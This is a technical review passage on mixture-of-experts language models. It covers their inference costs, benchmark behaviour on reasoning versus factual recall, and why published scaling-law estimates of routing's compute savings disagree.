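At short contexts, the routed model spends a tenth as much time on arithmetic as the dense model, but sending tokens to their experts takes 17 times as long as that arithmetic. At 128,000 tokens, the caches leave room for few requests, and reading weights from memory takes most of the time. At millions of tokens, reading the cache takes most of the time for both models, and the difference between them nearly disappears.

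These figures are calculated rather than measured, and one assumption favours the dense model. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena set its size to 5 × 8/256 of DeepSeek-V3's total parameters, or about 105 billion. But 8/256 is the share of experts that run, and about 5.5 percent of the parameters are active. A dense model with five times the active parameters would have 185 billion. If its speed fell in proportion to its larger size, its advantage would shrink to a factor of about 1.2 at 1,000 tokens and 2.5 at 128,000.

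A larger serving cluster should also reduce the penalty for memory reads. According to *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026), DeepSeek generates tokens with the model on 320 chips and puts one expert on each, so every expert receives tokens from a larger pool of requests than in a 64-chip cluster. To handle uneven load, a fifth of the 320 chips hold spare copies of the busiest experts, and the system reassigns them about every ten minutes as demand shifts.

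Developers can also reduce communication. *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) describes a rearranged model that needs fewer synchronisation points per token. In serving tests on Nvidia H100 chips, it generated text 28 to 36 percent faster than a baseline with 31.5 billion total and 3.5 billion active parameters. The tests used batches of four requests and untuned serving software.

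### Measurements on small devices

A laptop usually serves one request at a time, which should suit a routed model. In *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the routed model OLMoE with three dense models on an Apple laptop with 16 GB of memory and an Nvidia Jetson board with 8 GB. All four models had weights compressed to about 4 bits.

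| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Laptop, tokens per second | Board, tokens per second | Board, peak memory (GiB) | Board, joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion | 127.4 | 33.4 | 1.87 | 0.45 |
| OLMoE (routed) | 1.3 billion | 6.9 billion | 114.5 | 22.9 | 8.01 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 88.0 | 24.6 | 2.09 | 0.56 |
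| Gemma 2 | 2.0 billion | 2.0 billion | 59.9 | 15.4 | 3.44 | 0.93 |

They conclude that on hardware limited by memory bandwidth, the resources needed to run a model depend on its total parameters. The memory measurements support this, but the speed measurements do not. OLMoE has by far the most total parameters of the models tested, yet it is faster than Gemma 2 on both devices. On the laptop, it is somewhat faster than linear interpolation between the two nearest dense models predicts for 1.3 billion active parameters. On the board, it is about 19 percent slower than predicted, possibly because it had filled the memory and depended on compressed swap space.

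Most of the reported energy gap must come from time spent outside steady generation, such as processing the prompt, because OLMoE's average power divided by its generation speed is 0.37 joules per token, close to Llama's 0.34. The router did not cause the slowdown, since it took less than 9 percent of the expert layers' computing time on the board. Alfarizy and colleagues did not measure the quality of the answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra memory improves them.

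### Choosing a model with serving in mind

Developers can also plan for serving costs before training. Yun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Inference-optimal Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models*, fitted a scaling law to dense models and to models with 4 to 32 experts, two of them active per token. They combined it with timings on A100 chips to estimate the cost per generated token, and found that this cost rises roughly in line with total parameters.

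Among models sized for the lowest loss their training budgets allowed, those with 4 or 8 experts gave the best quality for a given serving cost. But they took far more compute to train. A model with 16 experts reached the same loss as one with 4 experts using 24 to 43 percent of the training FLOPs.

A better compromise was to train a smaller routed model on more text. With the same training budget and loss as the best dense model, an 8-expert model cost 32 to 38 percent as much to serve. The apparent contradiction with Adhinarayanan and Jayasena's results comes from differences between the models. The 8-expert model runs a quarter of its experts per token and has roughly a quarter of the dense model's active parameters. That puts q near 4 and qs near 1, so it reads about as many weights per token as the dense model. Each request's cache is also smaller, so more requests fit in memory.

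Yun and colleagues predict the serving advantage for models with few experts and training budgets above 5 × 10^21 FLOPs, more than 40 times the budgets of their own runs. The large routed models of late 2026 are much sparser, so a dense model of equal quality would probably have far fewer parameters than the routed model has in total. In that case, memory traffic favours the dense model.

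## Whether lower loss means better performance on tasks

Nearly all the scaling laws described so far predict the average loss on held-out text. Only a few tokens in that text are the answer to a factual question or the result of a sum, so two models can have the same average loss even if one is better at facts and the other at arithmetic. If routed and dense models differ in this way, a compute multiplier measured at equal loss will be too high for some tasks and too low for others.

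### Early comparisons of routed and dense models

For *Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained dense models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters and routed models with 200 million to 3 billion active parameters, using 3 of 8 experts per token. Both followed the same kind of scaling law, and the routed models had lower test loss for the same compute.

In their fit, the compute per token of the best dense model grows as F^0.507 and that of the best routed model as F^0.590, where F is the training budget. The number of training tokens grows as F^0.493 for the dense model and F^0.410 for the routed model. They conclude that routed models use training data 16.37 percent more efficiently. That figure is the percentage by which 0.590 exceeds 0.507, so it describes how the best model size grows with the budget, not how many tokens a routed model saves.

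Later studies disagree about these exponents. The joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues implies that tokens should grow as F^0.48 for dense models and F^0.42 for models with 8 experts, close to Wang's values. By contrast, the 2025 fits by Tian and colleagues give routed models a higher best token count than dense models, by a margin that grows with the budget.

Wang and colleagues also tested their models on several benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on TriviaQA (trivia questions), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), MATH (competition problems) and MATH401 (arithmetic).

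| Model | Active parameters | TriviaQA | MMLU | MATH | MATH401 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.9 billion | 20.6 | 22.4 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Routed | 1.5 billion | 26.3 | 25.3 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Routed | 3.0 billion | 56.1 | 29.2 | 6.7 | 40.1 |
| Dense | 7.0 billion | 54.7 | 28.7 | 5.3 | 49.1 |

They conclude that the advantage of routing holds across diverse test sets. The last two rows support this for trivia, where the routed model matches the dense one, but not for arithmetic, where it is 9 points behind. Later studies found the same pattern. The other two columns are of little use for comparing the models, since both score close to chance on MMLU and fail almost all the MATH problems. The two models are about the same total size, because a model that runs 3 of 8 experts and has 3 billion active parameters stores roughly 7 billion in total.

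Abnar and colleagues gave their models a few worked examples of each task in the prompt and plotted the error against the pretraining loss. On tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, the loss predicted the error at every sparsity. But on the reading comprehension tests CoQA and SQuAD, which ask questions about a passage in the prompt, denser models did better than sparser ones with the same loss. Abnar and colleagues suggest that the sparser models did worse because they do less arithmetic per token when answering, but they say this needs further analysis.

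### The best sparsity for mathematics

The most detailed evidence comes from Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, a talk at ICLR 2026. They trained routed models with vectors of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 numbers, 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 experts per token. Every model had 16 layers and trained on the same 125 billion tokens of web text, scientific writing and mathematics, so training compute depended almost entirely on active parameters.

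Adding experts lowered training and validation loss and improved scores on TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a short text. On these two benchmarks, the loss predicted the score regardless of sparsity. On GSM8K and GSM-Plus, two sets of school-level math word problems, accuracy rose and then fell as experts were added, while the loss kept falling. At equal training loss, models that ran more experts per token solved more of these problems.

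The best sparsity for word problems depended on compute. In models with few active parameters, more idle experts helped. In models with many, denser designs won. Accuracy peaked when the model had about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all parameters, which means a total size of about 6 billion. The table shows what that size implies for each width, calculated from the published layer dimensions:

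| Length of the vectors | Parameters per expert, all layers | Experts per layer at the peak | Share active with 2 experts per token | Share active with 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 million | 248 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1,024 | 101 million | 61 | 3% | 26% |
| 2,048 | 403 million | 15 | 13% | 100% |

If the peak is at the same total size for every width, the narrowest models barely reach it with 256 experts, so adding experts always helps them. The widest models pass it with 16. The shift towards denser designs at higher compute may then result from the fixed number of tokens, since the best total size stays the same while the active part grows. A developer with a larger budget would normally train on more text. Ling-1T, for example, trained on more than 20 tokens per total parameter despite being very sparse. Nakamura and colleagues expect the extra text to move the best design back towards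 sparsity, even for reasoning.

They trained only one model on more text. It has vectors of 2,048 numbers and runs 2 of 16 experts.

| Training tokens | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 27.9% | 42.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| 1 trillion | 53.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 21.4% |

The longer run had about 150 tokens per parameter, far above 20, and its word-problem scores still rose. The peak therefore appears when model size changes at a fixed number of tokens, and doesn't mean that more text would hurt. Word-problem scores rose much less than TriviaQA scores, a difference Nakamura and colleagues attribute to the extra text, which was mostly web pages with little mathematics. Because this run used one of the denser designs, it doesn't show whether a shortage of tokens causes the decline in the sparsest models. Training those models on more text would test that.

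The learning rate could also explain part of the decline. All the models in the main sweep used the same peak rate, although Tian and colleagues later found that sparser models need a lower one. Nakamura and colleagues found that a lower learning rate gave better reasoning at the same training loss, so a shared rate could have hurt the sparsest models most. They say that the effect of sparsity persists when they control for the learning rate, but their separate learning-rate experiment used only models with 2 of 16 experts active, so it can't show how sparsity and learning rate interact.

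They repeated the sweep for programming, with 95 billion tokens of Python code and 30 billion of web text. On HumanEval and MBPP, which test the writing of short programs, denser models again did better once the active part was large. To get enough code, they trained on the same code four times. According to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data than dense models do. Repetition may therefore partly explain why the sparser models did worse on code.

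### Reinforcement learning and extra computation

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, which could close the gap. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question, five in this case, and rewards those that beat the group's average. Training on GSM8K problems improved accuracy, but accuracy still rose and then fell as the number of experts increased. The same pattern appeared when they trained on MATH problems instead.

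They also had each model answer every problem 128 times and took the most common answer. This raised the scores but did not remove the decline. With more samples, the decline eased in models that ran 8 experts per token and became steeper in models that ran 2. Running more experts at answer time than in training did not help. A model trained with 2 of 128 experts active had the best accuracy after voting when it still ran 2.

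The result for reinforcement learning is less certain. The pretraining text contained GSM8K training problems and synthetic problems derived from them. When Nakamura and colleagues removed these and trained again, the effect of sparsity stayed the same for single answers and for voting, but changed somewhat after reinforcement learning. They leave explaining this change to future work. The evidence that fine-tuning preserves the best sparsity therefore comes mostly from models that had already seen similar problems.

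Abnar and colleagues tested whether another kind of extra computation, writing longer answers, improves accuracy. They gave GSM8K problems to dense Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and one routed model from the same family. They had a language model rewrite the worked solutions in the prompt to between 5 and 100 words, and the tested models wrote longer or shorter solutions to match. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with solution length, from 20 to 70 percent for the largest dense model and from 1 to 5 percent for the smallest.

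The routed model gained more per word than a dense model with the same number of active parameters would. The paper concludes that routed models benefit more from extra computation at answer time. A simpler explanation is that the routed model was better overall. Larger dense models also gained more per word, and the routed model has several times as many total parameters as active ones. The experiment included only one routed model, so it can't separate the two explanations.

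### Stored facts and multi-step computation

These results fit the idea that the number of facts a model can recall depends on its total parameters, while its ability to work through several steps depends on its active parameters. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) tested both claims in *Mixture of Parrots*, using proofs, artificial tasks and pretrained models.

Suppose a model must learn an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of n random sequences. There are 2^n possible sets of labels, and a model with W parameters of b bits each can represent at most 2^(bW) functions, so W must be at least n/b. A dense model uses all of those parameters for every token. A routed model with K experts can send about n/K sequences to each expert. If its vectors have m numbers, its active parameters are roughly

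n/K + K·m

where the second term is the router. The sum is smallest when K = √(n/m), which gives 2√(nm) active parameters. For a billion sequences and vectors of 1,000 numbers, leaving out logarithmic factors, a thousand experts would do the job with about 2 million active parameters and a billion in total.

The proof about reasoning concerns the task of deciding whether a two-step path connects two given points in a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. In a one-layer model, attention must gather all the relevant information into one vector before the feed-forward layer processes it. If the vector is too short to hold that information, adding experts cannot recover it. At equal total parameters, a model with K experts has vectors shorter by a factor of about √K, so a dense model can solve the task on graphs where the routed model fails. A dense model with equally short vectors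 would fail too, because the limit comes from vector length. Deeper models can pass information along in several steps, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them.

In the experiments, 12-layer models memorised phone books of invented names and numbers. The largest book a model could recall with over 90 percent accuracy depended on its total number of parameters. One routed model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many parameters. Other models learned to find the shortest path between two points in graphs of 50 points. Their accuracy depended on the number of active parameters, and adding experts helped little.

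Jelassi and colleagues then pretrained routed and dense models on about 63 billion tokens each. Their results, and those of the studies at equal loss, depend on what the comparison holds equal:

| Study | What is equal | Recall of facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | Total parameters | About the same | Dense better |
| Jelassi and colleagues | Validation perplexity | Routed better | About the same |
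| Abnar and colleagues | Pretraining loss | About the same at every sparsity | Denser better on reading comprehension |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Training loss | About the same at every sparsity | More active experts better |

The second and fourth rows seem to conflict on reasoning, but model size may explain the difference. Based on its published dimensions, Jelassi and colleagues' largest routed model had about 4 billion parameters, or 15 tokens per parameter. That is close to the ratio at which Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning performance peaked, so Jelassi and colleagues hardly tested the sizes at which extra experts hurt. The studies also sort tasks differently. Jelassi and colleagues classify HellaSwag as reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues classify it as memorization, and in their sweep its results follow the same pattern as those for trivia questions.

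The evidence is much stronger for facts than for reasoning. On reasoning, the one-layer proof and the shortest-path task are both artificial, and in Jelassi's models the active parameter count changed only with width. Nakamura's sweep also varies the number of experts per token, so it can separate the effect of active parameters from that of width. Designs with equal active parameters did about equally well regardless of the number of experts per token, which suggests that the amount of arithmetic per token matters more than width.

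A third possible cause is that extra experts help a model memorise its training problems. Jelassi and colleagues found that, above 159 million parameters, routed models had a wider gap between accuracy on training problems and on new ones than dense models of the same total size. That gap is consistent with memorisation but doesn't show that memorisation caused the lower scores on new problems.

### Scaling laws for separate skills

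For factual recall, a law based on total parameters fits released models reasonably well. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) asked open models 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity and fitted accuracy to the logarithm of the parameter count. Accuracy rose about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, for both dense and routed models. Across 41 routed models, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in accuracy, while active parameters explained 41 percent.

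These models differ in training text and in how often they decline to answer, so the fit is rough. Its size estimates are within a factor of two for 72 percent of open models. Li also found that recall at a given size hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, whereas reasoning scores at a given size have risen quickly. That supports the idea that better training can't reduce the storage that facts need.

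*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and judge whether a statement is true. The classifier's error was 0.044 for Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which has 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. The trend for dense Qwen3.5 models gives an error of 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion. Interpolating between these on a logarithmic scale shows that the routed model's error matches that of a dense model with about 13 billion parameters. Gemma-4 26B-A4B, which has 4 billion active parameters, matches a dense model with about 15 billion.

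Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested whether the best split between parameters and tokens depends on the skill. They trained dense models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters with nine compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. For each of 19 test sets of factual questions or programming, they found the model size with the lowest loss on the correct answer at each budget. At the same budget, the best models for factual questions were larger and trained on less text than the best models for programming.

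The training text accounts for part of this, since 58 percent of it was documents rich in facts and 20 percent was documents containing code. When Roberts and colleagues raised the share of code, the best parameter count for programming rose. But at equal shares of relevant text, the best count was still higher for factual questions. They ran this check only at the smallest budget, and they used programming as a stand-in for all reasoning.

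None of their models was routed, so their results apply to routing only indirectly. Routing adds parameters, which help with factual questions, and the compute it saves can be used to train on more text, which helps with programming. Their results therefore don't predict that routing is bad for programming. But they don't account for the extra training tokens that a model with more total parameters needs, which Nakamura and colleagues found to matter.

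The choice of validation text also affects the scaling law. At their smallest budget, Roberts and colleagues found that the best parameter count shifted by almost 50 percent between validation sets for some training mixtures. At the three largest budgets, the difference still exceeded 10 percent. Compute multipliers can vary much more, as they did between in-domain text and the Pile in Artetxe and colleagues' results.

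## Why estimates of the gain differ so much

At a training budget of 10^20 FLOPs, four published scaling laws give compute multipliers for routing of 2.9, 4.4, 4.5 and about 20. Over the next hundredfold increase in compute, the multiplier halves in one law and rises in the other three. Some of the spread comes from differences in model design, since many small experts should outperform a few large ones. Much of the rest comes from how the researchers trained their dense baselines and how far they extrapolated their loss curves.

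### The estimates side by side

The laws describe quite different models. In this table, granularity is the parameter count of a standard dense layer divided by that of one expert.

| Study | Experts run per token | Activation ratio | Granularity | Dense baseline | Largest routed run (FLOPs) | Largest dense run (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 16 of 1,024 | 1.6% | 16 | Best size and token count under a fitted law | 2 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^19 |
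| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1 of 32 | 3.1% | 1 | The same law with one expert | 3 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^20 |
| Tian and colleagues | 12 of 384 | 3.1% | 16 | Model with every expert active | 6 × 10^20 | 6 × 10^20 |
| Clark and colleagues | 1 of 64, in every second layer | 1.6% | 1 | Dense model trained on the same 130 billion tokens | 10^21 | 10^21 |

Clark's law gives effective parameter counts, which are easy to convert to compute multipliers because every model was trained on 130 billion tokens. Training a base model of 128 million parameters takes 10^20 FLOPs. With 64 Sinkhorn-BASE experts, that model matches a dense model of about 565 million parameters, which takes 4.4 times the compute to train on the same text.

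The next table gives all four multipliers at the same routed training budgets. Checking a multiplier of m at a budget F requires training a dense model with m × F FLOPs. The last column gives the highest budget at which both the routed model and its dense match fall within the range of compute the team used in training.

| Study | 10^20 FLOPs | 10^21 FLOPs | 10^22 FLOPs | Highest budget covered by training runs |
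|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 18 | 20 | 22 | 10^18 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3 × 10^19 |
| Tian and colleagues | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 10^20 |
| Clark and colleagues | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3 × 10^20 |

The first row comes from the losses Krajewski's team published for their best models. It gives a gain of 18 at 10^20 FLOPs, close to the 20 they report.

Only two of the twelve values, those of Tian and Clark at 10^20, lie within the range of the runs behind them. The other ten extend at least one curve past its data. Ludziejewski's sweep reached 5 × 10^20 FLOPs, but only with dense models and models with 4 experts. At that budget, the law gives a multiplier of about 1.4 for 4 experts.

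Direct measurements at larger compute budgets are rare. Tian's comparison of Ling-mini-beta with a dense model gives a gain of about 7 at 5 × 10^21 FLOPs. The interpolated results of Artetxe and colleagues range from 2.1 to 14.4, and the choice of test text accounts for much of that range.

Estimates also depend on how performance is measured. Ling-mini-beta and its dense counterpart finished with nearly equal loss and similar average benchmark scores, 45.5 and 44.0. But the routed model scored 35.7 against 48.0 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 51.8 against 35.4 on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test. A multiplier based on equal BBH scores would be well below 7, while one based on equal HumanEval-Plus scores would be well above 7.

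### How much of the gap comes from design

Ludziejewski's and Tian's models both activate 3.1 percent of their experts, but Ludziejewski's experts are much larger, with an inner width three times the length of the model's vectors. Putting that width into Tian's formula gives multipliers of 1.9, 2.4 and 3.1 at the three budgets, against Ludziejewski's 2.9, 3.1 and 3.4. At 10^22 FLOPs, the gap between the two laws shrinks from a factor of 2.1 to 1.1. The match is only rough because Tian's team didn't test experts this large. Still, expert size seems to explain most of the disagreement between the two studies at large budgets.

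Design does not explain Krajewski's result, because Tian's formula gives a multiplier of only about 5.5 at 10^20 FLOPs even for a model that activates 1 in 64 experts. The gap between the two estimates is smaller in terms of loss. Krajewski's best routed model at that budget has a predicted loss of about 2.58. If the multiplier were 5.5, a dense model would reach the same loss with 5.5 × 10^20 FLOPs, but Krajewski's dense law predicts 2.75 at that budget. The two estimates would therefore agree if the dense models had a loss about 0.17 lower. The shared learning rate in Krajewski's runs could account for part of that difference.

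### Small errors, large multipliers

Krajewski's dense law gives a loss of 3.01 at 10^20 FLOPs and 2.57 at 2 × 10^21. Twenty times the compute therefore lowers the loss by only 0.44. Since compute has such a weak effect on loss, a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. For a curve with floor c and compute exponent s, an error of δ in a loss L changes the estimated compute by a factor of roughly

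exp(δ / (s · (L − c)))

With s = 0.0632 and L − c = 2.54, an error of 0.1 gives a factor of about 1.9. At 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, where less of the loss is left to remove, the same error gives about 2.2. The factor is larger still under Ludziejewski's dense law, because its floor is higher:

| Error in loss | Factor in compute at 10^20 FLOPs, Krajewski's dense law | Same, Ludziejewski's dense law |
|---|---|---|
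| 0.01 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 6.6 |

Random scatter is too small to explain the disagreements. The typical error of Krajewski's fit is 0.015 in loss, equivalent to about 10 percent in compute. Differences between random seeds, up to 0.01 in Clark's runs, have a smaller effect. The disagreements come from errors that shift a whole class of models in the same direction, such as a poor learning rate for the dense models or a formula that curves the wrong way outside the range of its data. Averaging over more runs doesn't remove these errors.

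### The floor and the formula

The floor c is the loss of a model with unlimited size and data, which nobody can observe, so it has to be fitted. Krajewski's team fitted it to the routed models, got 0.47, and used the same value for the dense ones. Ludziejewski's team used a different text collection, fitted one floor to all their models, and got 1.36. Tian's team defined the multiplier with a power law that has no floor.

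Changing the floor can change both the size of the multiplier and its trend. The table starts from Krajewski's routed and dense curves at 10^19 FLOPs, keeps each curve's loss and slope at that point, and extends the curves after changing only the floor.

| Floor | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs | Multiplier at 10^21 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 0.47 | 18 | 20 |
| 1.36 | 26 | 36 |

The three versions are nearly indistinguishable around 10^19 FLOPs, but one has a constant multiplier and another has a multiplier that grows by 40 percent for every tenfold increase in compute. A floor of 1.36 is probably too high for the text Krajewski used. Sarkar and colleagues, who used a similar web collection and the same tokenizer, get a floor of about 0.50 for a dense model, although their data do not determine that number precisely either.

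The formulas also limit which trends a fit can find. Tian's formula makes the multiplier at a fixed design a power of the training budget, so if the fitted exponent is positive, the multiplier must keep growing. In Clark's formula, a positive interaction term guarantees a cutoff at some model size. Neither formula can describe a multiplier that rises and then levels off, which is plausible. Tian's runs for each design covered a roughly 300-fold range of compute, too little to distinguish steady growth from slowing growth.

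### Runs far from the best split

A compute multiplier compares the best dense model with the best routed model at each budget, so the runs should include models near the best split between parameters and tokens, but some sweeps contain none. The table lists training tokens per active parameter.

| Study | Range in the training runs | Best dense model at 10^20 FLOPs, according to the study's law |
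|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 190 to more than 20,000 | 44 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 0.4 to 73 | 6 |
| Clark and colleagues | 100 to 8,700 | – |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 11 to 70 | – |

All of Krajewski's models trained on at least four times as many tokens per parameter as the law recommends for a dense model. The dense runs used between 16 and 66 billion tokens, so the exponent that describes how loss falls with tokens was estimated from only a fourfold range. The predictions for large budgets apply that exponent to trillions of tokens.

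Ludziejewski's sweep covers the region around its optimum, but under its law the best dense model is trained on 6 tokens per parameter, compared with 44 under Krajewski's law and 20 under the usual rule. The gains from routing under the two laws are therefore relative to very different dense baselines, even though each baseline is optimal under its own law.

Ludziejewski's team tried many starting points for the fit and kept the coefficients with the lowest combined error on the fitted runs and the 30 held-out runs. Because the held-out runs helped choose the coefficients, their low error of 0.004 slightly overstates how accurately the fit would predict new runs.

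### Coefficients that trade off against one another

A law can predict loss accurately even when its individual coefficients mean very little. Sarkar's team refitted their own eleven-coefficient law from 400 new starting points and found that the coefficients can change together over a long range with almost no effect on the quality of the fit. The data determine only two of them, the exponents on tokens (0.207) and granularity (0.951). Each appears in only one place in the formula, where no other coefficient can compensate for a change in it.

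Their table also lists a narrow interval for each coefficient, such as 0.104 to 0.106 for the exponent on total parameters. Sarkar and colleagues warn that these intervals understate the uncertainty because the resampling always started from the fitted point and explored only nearby values.

That exponent is only loosely determined. The law's size term is 8.46/N^0.105, but 15.8/N^0.15 + 0.25 stays within 0.01 of it across the sweep's model sizes, from 0.2 to 79 billion total parameters. The exponent could therefore be over 40 percent higher, and the floor 0.56 instead of 0.31, with almost the same fit. At a trillion parameters, the two versions differ by about 0.03, roughly four times the law's typical held-out error.

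If the token exponent stayed the same, the compute exponent s would rise by 25 percent, from 0.070 to 0.087. Routed and dense models differ in s by 2 percent in Krajewski's main fit and 4 percent in Ludziejewski's fit for 32 experts. A difference that small is meaningful only if both classes of model have the same floor and formula, and even then it is fragile.

Sarkar's separate fits for each granularity show the same problem. Each fit matched its own runs very well, with held-out errors between 0.0002 and 0.0037, but the coefficients changed substantially from one granularity to the next. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that an exponent describes the architecture.

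### The precedent in dense models

Training choices have changed a scaling law before. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best parameter count grows as compute to the power 0.73, but Hoffmann and colleagues later found an exponent of about 0.5, even though both groups studied dense transformers.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and traced it to three choices. Kaplan's compute count left out the output layer, which turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The warmup, the period in which the learning rate climbs to its peak, was too long for small models. The optimizer settings did not change with model size. After correcting these choices, Porian's team got results that agreed closely with Hoffmann's law. They also found that careful decay of the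 learning rate was not essential, although Hoffmann's team had blamed Kaplan's learning-rate schedule.

Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) emphasises how Kaplan counted parameters. Kaplan left out the vocabulary tables, which make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study at small scale and counted parameters Kaplan's way, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

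A dense baseline that divides its compute poorly between parameters and training tokens inflates any compute multiplier measured against it. Gopher, the larger model that Chinchilla outperformed, is an older example with too many parameters for its training tokens. Under Krajewski's dense scaling law, a model with the best split would reach Gopher's predicted loss with about two thirds of the compute, so multipliers measured against a baseline like Gopher would be about 1.5 times too high.

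Studies of routed models have the same counting problem. Krajewski's team leave out the vocabulary tables, while Ludziejewski's team include them in active parameters and training compute. The tables make up about 65 percent of the 79 million parameters in Ludziejewski's smallest dense model and about 9 percent of the parameters in the largest. Since the best routed model has fewer active parameters than the dense model it matches, the tables take up a larger share of its counted compute. Leaving them out of both counts would raise the multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs from 2.9 to about 3.3. This increase is modest, but larger than the growth Ludziejewski's law predicts over a tenfold increase in compute.

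### A winner at one size can lose at another

Researchers usually choose an architecture by comparing small models, which is reliable only if the ranking stays the same as models grow. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained ten architectures, including the Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts that sends each token to one expert, over a range of sizes. The best architecture changed with scale. A comparison at a single size can't reveal this, because it doesn't show how fast each architecture's loss falls as the model grows.

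Rankings among routed models also depend on the training budget. In the 2025 runs by Krajewski, Chochowski and Korzekwa, models with small experts overtook those with large experts only with longer training. Sarkar's 250-billion-parameter model caught up with the 126-billion-parameter one only late in training. Clark and colleagues ask researchers to test new routing methods at several model sizes and expert counts, and warn against extrapolating from a single size.

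The multipliers in the second table also switch order. At 10^20 FLOPs, Clark's design with 64 experts saves more than Ludziejewski's with 32, and at 10^22 it saves less. No experiment has compared the two designs directly, so the reversal may come from the scaling laws rather than the models. Clark's team held the number of tokens fixed while Ludziejewski's let it vary, which is enough to produce opposite trends.

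### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison would train dense and routed models on the same text, with the learning rate and batch size tuned separately for each class at several sizes. For each class, the runs would cover splits between parameters and tokens on both sides of the best one. The report would give the measured loss of every run, as Clark's team did, so that others could refit the results with a different loss floor or formula. It would also give the multiplier under several choices of floor and formula, because the spread between them reflects the uncertainty better than resampling within one formula.

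The dense model in the comparison must actually be trained at the budget the multiplier implies. Checking Tian's predicted multiplier of 7.2 at 10^22 FLOPs takes a dense run of about 7 × 10^22 FLOPs. On 256 Nvidia B200 chips at 40 percent utilization, that would take less than four days, which any large developer can afford.

Measuring how the multiplier changes with compute is harder. If it grows as fast as Tian's formula predicts, a tenfold increase in compute shifts the routed model's loss relative to its dense match by 0.02 to 0.03, which pairs of models at two or three budgets would show. Ludziejewski's law, and Krajewski's at a fixed expert size, predict a shift of less than 0.01 per tenfold increase, no more than the difference between random seeds. Detecting it would take several runs of each model at each budget, and budgets that span a factor of at least 100.

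A paper should also state the conditions behind its headline number: the test text, the activation ratio, the expert size, the total parameters of both models, and whether the budget includes the router and vocabulary tables. Reporting chip-hours alongside FLOPs would show how much of the saving remains on real hardware.
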